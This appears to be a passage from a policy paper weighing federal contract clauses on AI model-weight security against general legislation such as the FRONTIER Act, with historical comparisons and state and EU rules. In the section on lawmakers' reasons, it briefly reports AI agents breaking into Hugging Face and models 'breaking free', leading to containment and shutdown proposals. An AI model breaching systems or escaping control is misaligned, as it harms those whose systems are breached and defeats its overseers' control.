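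Associations of companies that sell to the government were among those who commented on the June draft. One was the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which submitted *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) also responded. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, asked GSA to clarify the scope, narrow its ownership claims and ease the duties on developers of open-weight models, and GSA made changes on all three points. PSC also asked for a phased start, but the clause took effect for all new solicitations on one date.

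Anyone could comment, including researchers worried about stolen weights. But a company knows what a contract term will cost it, while a person who might one day be harmed by a theft has little reason to read a draft acquisition regulation. The same imbalance affects ordinary rulemaking and lobbying in Congress. With a formal rule, GSA would at least publish an explanation of how it had weighed the main comments.

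### What the public can see

A standard clause is public, because companies have to read it before they bid. The terms of an individual agreement are much harder to find. The government's spending website, USAspending.gov, lists who received a contract, how much money the agency committed and a short description of the work, but it does not provide the contract's text. Defense Department entries appear about 90 days late, and classified contracts do not appear at all. A lab that supplies its model through a company such as Palantir may not appear either.

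Anyone can request a contract under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use by ruling that information can be confidential even if its release would not cause substantial competitive harm. Requests can also take years, and some requesters, like The Intercept, have to sue.

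Contractors sometimes go to court to keep their reports secret. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing workforce reports the company had filed as a defense contractor. The Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act gave Chrysler no right to block disclosure, but that it could ask a court to review the agency's decision to release the reports. An AI lab could seek the same review if an agency planned to release its security reports, and it would often have a better reason, because the reports could help a thief.

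This justifies hiding the details of a lab's defenses, but not everything about its obligations. An agency could publish the security level a contract requires, whether the lab passed its last inspection and how many waivers officials had granted. This would let Congress and the public see whether the government was enforcing its own terms, without revealing to an attacker how to get in.

OpenAI published only some of the terms of its agreement with the Defense Department. It said the terms tied its limits on surveillance and weapons to laws and policies "as they exist today". Tillipman pointed out that, without the full text, outsiders could not tell how that wording would apply if the government later changed a policy or reinterpreted a law.

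The published terms still mattered, because people could object to them. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Altman amended the terms in response, and OpenAI said the Pentagon had assured it that defense intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement.

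The amendments came within days, faster than any rulemaking could have, but they concerned a subject people cared about. A weak requirement for guarding model weights would be unlikely to start a boycott, even if a lab disclosed it. Other arrangements have stayed private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported on secret safety measures that the administration was developing with AI companies. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

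### How open defense legislation is

Defense legislation is also less open than comparisons with contracts usually suggest. The Senate Armed Services Committee normally drafts its version of the annual defense act in closed session. Senior members of both chambers then negotiate the final text in private, and classified annexes cover parts of the funding. For the fiscal 2026 act, which contains section 1513, negotiators released a compromise of more than 3,000 pages on December 7, 2025, and the House passed it three days later. Earlier versions of many provisions had been public for months, but few members are likely to have studied the final wording of every section.

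GSA's clause arguably received more outside scrutiny than section 1513 did. Companies had nearly seven weeks to examine an eight-page draft in the Federal Register, and GSA rewrote large parts of it in response. Comparing a hurried contract with an ideal statute unfairly favors the statute.

Legislation still has features that GSA's process lacked. Members of Congress vote on the record, so voters can hold them responsible. They can consider people who have no interest in selling to the government, and no official can later change the enacted text without another vote. Legislators can also respond to a contract rule they dislike, though usually after the President has acted. On the day Clinton issued his order on strikers, a member of the House introduced a bill to cancel it, according to the House Committee on Economic and Educational Opportunities' *House Report 104-163*. In 2011, while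 an order requiring contractors to disclose their political spending was still a draft, Congress blocked defense agencies from imposing that requirement.

Section 1513 largely leaves the Defense Department to decide how much the security standard will be debated. If the Secretary puts the standard into the DFARS through formal rulemaking, labs and outsiders can comment before it becomes permanent. If the department instead writes the standard into separate agreements with the labs, the public may never see the terms.

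## Whether contract rules lead to legislation or delay it

History supports the view that contract rules are a stopgap until legislation passes slightly more than the view that they delay it. Congress passed general laws on wages and car safety about two years after imposing similar rules on federal suppliers, but in both cases an outside event did more than the contract rule to get the law passed. A third contract rule, on cloud security, took eleven years to become a statute, which still covers only companies that sell to the government. Security incidents and state legislation have also done more than federal contracts to prompt current proposals for a frontier AI law.

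### Wages and hours

In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which the Roosevelt administration had approved minimum wages and maximum hours for whole industries. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins had prepared two bills in case this happened, one setting labor standards for federal suppliers and the other for employers generally. The supplier bill was easier to defend in court, because the government was only choosing the terms of its own purchases.

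Congress passed the supplier bill in June 1936 as the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act. Companies with federal supply contracts above $10,000 had to pay a minimum wage set by the Labor Secretary and overtime after eight hours a day or 40 a week, and they could not employ children. Early in 1937 the Navy had trouble buying steel because producers would not accept the 40-hour week. The shortage eased after U.S. Steel agreed to that limit with a union in March.

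The general law became possible when the Supreme Court changed course. On March 29, 1937 it upheld Washington State's minimum wage law, and two weeks later it took a broader view of Congress's power over interstate commerce. Supporters introduced the general bill in May. Opponents held it up in the House for a year, and Roosevelt signed the Fair Labor Standards Act in June 1938.

Walsh-Healey gave the Labor Department some practice in setting and enforcing wages, but Congress did not need it as a model for the Fair Labor Standards Act, since both laws drew on the earlier industry codes. It was a stopgap that protected some workers while the courts blocked protection for the rest. The comparison with AI is limited because the obstacle to an AI security law is political, so a court ruling will not remove it.

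### Government cars

Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama had held hearings on car safety since 1956. In August 1964 Congress passed his bill requiring GSA to set safety standards for the cars the government bought. The standards covered 17 features, including padded instrument panels and impact-absorbing steering columns. The government bought only tens of thousands of cars a year in a market of about nine million, but manufacturers made several of the features standard on cars for the public before any general law required them, probably because it made little sense to build a separate version for so few sales.

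The car industry is a better example of a buyer's standard spreading than anything in the AI market so far. A carmaker wants one production line, so it has reason to build every car to a large buyer's standard, whereas a lab can easily keep its federal customers on separate servers.

The general law followed a scandal. Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry's safety record, in November 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologized at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Manufacturers had hoped to rely on voluntary standards and an agreement among the states, but Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. Neither chamber recorded a vote against it.

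GSA's work proved useful once Congress had decided to act. The 1966 act required officials to issue the first general standards by January 31, 1967, less than five months after its passage, and to base them on existing standards. The resulting standards drew heavily on GSA's list. A security clause for AI labs could save a future regulator time in the same way if someone had already tested its requirements at a real lab.

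### Cloud security

OMB created FedRAMP, the program for vetting cloud providers, in a December 2011 memo. Agencies had been checking the same services separately, and the program let them share one assessment. But GAO reported in 2019 that 15 of the 24 major agencies it surveyed did not always use the program.

In February 2020 the House passed a bill to put FedRAMP into law, and Congress enacted a version in December 2022 as part of the annual defense act. Pressure for the law came more from the program's own users than from the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence reached federal agencies through a software supplier. Companies and agencies had complained for years about slow, repeated reviews, and the law requires agencies to presume that an existing authorization is adequate. The hack probably increased interest in the subject, but investigators discovered it only in December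 2020, after the House had passed its first bill.

The contract rule therefore helped produce a statute, but the statute improved only federal purchasing. A hospital that buys cloud storage gets no legal right to FedRAMP protection. Congress could treat AI security the same way, refining the rules for defense suppliers every year without ever covering a lab that sells nothing to the government. That would match the step of the trap in which the gap in coverage stays open. But FedRAMP does not show that contract terms caused such a gap, because few people were asking Congress for a general cloud security law.

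### Sequences that stalled

For other contract rules, a general law came much later or never. President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination by defense contractors in June 1941. After the war, Congress ended the committee that enforced the ban, and Southern senators blocked bills covering employers generally. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act 23 years after the order, following the protests in Birmingham and the March on Washington. The filibuster explains the delay much better than any belief that contracts had solved the problem.

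More recently, in February 2014, President Obama raised the minimum wage to $10.10 an hour for workers on new federal contracts and urged Congress to do the same for everyone. Congress had still not raised the general minimum of $7.25 when President Trump revoked Biden's $15 contractor wage in March 2025. Obama's order did not get the law passed, and it probably did not prevent it, because Republicans in Congress opposed the increase for other reasons. The Davis-Bacon Act has governed pay on federal construction since 1931, and Congress has never extended the Act's method of setting wages to private construction.

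These cases don't show how often contract rules become laws. Wages, cars and cloud security stand out partly because a law followed, and contract rules that led nowhere are easier to forget. A fair test would list every major contract rule from a given period and check whether a law followed each one. The cases do show that a contract rule can precede a law by two years or by 23, and that political opposition can explain a delay even if the contract rule did not contribute to it.

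### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill for a general AI law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced and sent to two House committees on July 23, 2026. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger developers fall into higher tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tier below.

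| Tier | Test over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond training a frontier model | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model it deploys |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers weight security; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
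| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

None of the bill's coverage tests involves selling to the government, so a lab could not avoid the bill by refusing federal work. The framework must also apply to all of a company's frontier models, and the outside assessments must consider internal use. Section 1513, by contrast, covers only AI that the Defense Department acquires.

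A critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to model weights and their theft or modification. The developer would have 72 hours to notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security once it had reasonable grounds to believe an incident had occurred. This duty would apply even if the theft harmed no one and involved no government data. Every frontier developer would then have to give the kind of notice that GSA dropped from its clause between the first draft and the final text.

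The bill is less definite about how secure the weights must be. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the Under Secretary has 180 days to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks. The bill has no equivalent of RAND's security levels. The independent verifiers would judge whether a lab's risk mitigation is "acceptable", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a lab could argue that a very useful model justifies a higher chance of theft.

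Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year would cost up to $365 million, about what Anthropic took in every two days in the third quarter of 2026. The stronger sanction is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also tie the restrictions to specified security measures. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and a willful violation would be a crime. No purchasing agency has a comparable power over a model it does not buy.

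The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If better methods allow a company to train a dangerous model with less computing power, the law might not cover that model.

### Preemption and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets but says states would keep their procurement rules. A state that wanted stricter security could still require it of its own AI suppliers, and the procurement exception would help the state answer the argument that defeated Wisconsin in *Gould*. The Act could therefore push states toward regulating by contract.

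The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

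Bullock's argument in favor is that serious regulation may become necessary within a few years, and the government cannot build the expertise in a matter of months. He doesn't think state laws can substitute for a federal agency. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, so auditors paid by the labs would tend to compete by being lenient. California lets a company comply with a framework that has very little in it, and he cites xAI's as an example. The draft gave the Commerce Department power to set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks.

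Against this, he argued that the draft's wording would override many state laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, including some that protect children, and prevent stronger state laws as AI became more dangerous. Since states pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, he feared the draft would lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely." The trap argument applies to this statute too, since a weak federal law that blocks stronger state laws could delay good regulation more than a contract clause, which doesn't block any laws.

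The sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, now supported the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had wanted procurement conditions as well as a law, still objected that the new preemption had no end date and would start immediately, while the market for independent verification would take years to develop.

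*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bargain behind the bill began to break down on November 19, when Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that no bill text had followed a week later.

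*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they have less reason to accept terms negotiated under a Republican majority. They will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The current bill lapses on January 3, 2027 unless it passes first.

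Even if the bill passed quickly, its requirements would take time to come into force. If it became law on the last day of this Congress, the first minimum requirements would be due around July 2027 and the labs' frameworks in January 2028. The verification duty would begin up to a year after Commerce licensed the first organization able to do the work. A security clause could protect some labs' weights in the meantime, so contracts may be useful even after Congress acts.

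### Voluntary promises

The administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. According to Bullock, the program under the June 2 executive order would have the National Security Agency evaluate the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release. Those evaluations would not test how well the lab guards the model.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Without a statute, he expects the government to keep handling serious risks case by case, through national security agencies. Much of this objection also applies to the supply chain designation that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

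On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A contract clause with the same promises would be an improvement, because a company that falsely certified compliance could face a fraud case.

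Voluntary promises may threaten legislation more than contracts do, since they are easier to obtain and let officials announce that every major lab has signed. But the accord does not seem to have reduced demand for a law so far. In the two months after it, Trahan's proposal became stricter and House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. The Democrats' election victory makes it impossible to say how Congress would otherwise have responded to the accord.

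### Rules that already apply without a contract

Frontier labs already have some security duties whether or not they sell to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models above the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar disclosures and sets up an oversight office. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

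California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes but sets no minimum level of protection. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's best model and no one was killed or injured, the lab would have no duty under that definition to tell the state.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be almost $1 billion on the $33 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

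| Measure | Companies covered | What it requires for model weights | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Nothing specific; the government tests models | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | General internal controls and an outside auditor | None |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish protections and follow them | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
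| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosures | Binding from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | Adequate cybersecurity | Fines up to 3 percent of turnover |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Report thefts; larger developers also publish protections that meet federal minimums | Bill in committee |

The EU AI Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity leaves much to interpretation. Companies that sign a voluntary EU code of practice agree to plan for insiders and for outside attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3. Meta declined to sign, but the act's requirement still applies to it. The act also covers only models placed on the European market, so a model that an American lab keeps for internal use may fall outside it.

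Labs that sell in Europe already face binding rules, but a federal security clause could add a specific level of protection, inspectors with security clearances, and some defense against state hackers. Neither California nor the EU has supplied these measures, which are also the most expensive for a lab to accept.

### The reasons lawmakers give

Lawmakers have mainly cited incidents and new AI abilities as reasons to legislate. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the June draft. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for the bill to include new language on containing AI models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Two days after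 OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill to let the government order AI shutdowns.

State law is the other common reason. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it will prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The June draft's main safety provisions borrowed heavily from the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). State laws have so far given Congress a tested text and the industry a reason to want one national rule, which is what supporters hope contracts will do.

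State laws may have softened the labs' resistance to federal legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers the subject, told Broadband Breakfast that a federal law based on them would face less industry opposition for that reason. But companies that help write a rule may also keep it mild, and a lab negotiating its own contract could do the same.

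No lawmaker or lab appears to have publicly cited a federal security clause as a reason to pass or reject a general law. The closest case is S. 5601, which Vincent described as a way to use purchasing power ahead of wider regulation. Public Knowledge has contrasted binding rules with "voluntary guardrails", not with contract terms. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence against the idea that contract rules delay legislation, because the government has not yet imposed a demanding clause on the security of model weights.

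The claim will become testable if the Defense Department issues its section 1513 standard. Committee records, lobbying disclosures and written comments would then be better evidence than public speeches, because labs can praise regulation in general while opposing each bill.

### Keeping a stopgap temporary

The simplest safeguard is an end date. Walsh-Healey had none and still governs federal supply contracts 90 years later. The 2022 FedRAMP law expires after five years unless Congress renews it. The safety duties and the preemption in the June AI draft would both have ended after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

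An end date makes Congress revisit a subject, but Congress may not act before the date passes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 during a government shutdown. If a weight-security clause lapsed in the same way, a lab could reconnect an isolated network before Congress acted. It would be safer to keep the clause in force until a general law with equal or stronger duties took effect. The agency could still be required to justify the clause publicly every two or three years.

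Agencies should keep their contract clauses until the protections in a general law are working. An agency that dropped its clause on the day the law passed would create the same kind of gap that ARI criticized in the FRONTIER Act.

An agency could make it harder to mistake contract rules for a complete measure by publishing the required security level, the number of waivers, and a list of known frontier developers that no federal security clause binds. The list would show legislators how much a general law would add, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

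Reports to Congress could include information that the public cannot see. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reports on safety incidents, with the companies' names removed, and a separate GAO report on whether the verification organizations were independent of the industry. A report on a contract clause should also list the requirements that proved too expensive or ineffective. The section 1513 update goes only to the defense committees, but the FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees. The members deciding on a general law may therefore never see what the Pentagon has learned, unless Congress orders the department to send them the same report.

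Congress could also plan in advance to turn contract rules into general ones, as it did in effect with cars in 1966. A general AI law could direct the Under Secretary to start from the tested parts of the Defense Department's standard and issue the first rules by a fixed date. Officials would have to remove requirements that make sense only for military systems and add protection for models the government never buys. The FRONTIER Act already calls for a yearly review of its minimum requirements, which would let Commerce strengthen them as attackers improve. But if the Defense Department's standard turned out to be weak, copying it would make its weaknesses part of the law for the entire industry.
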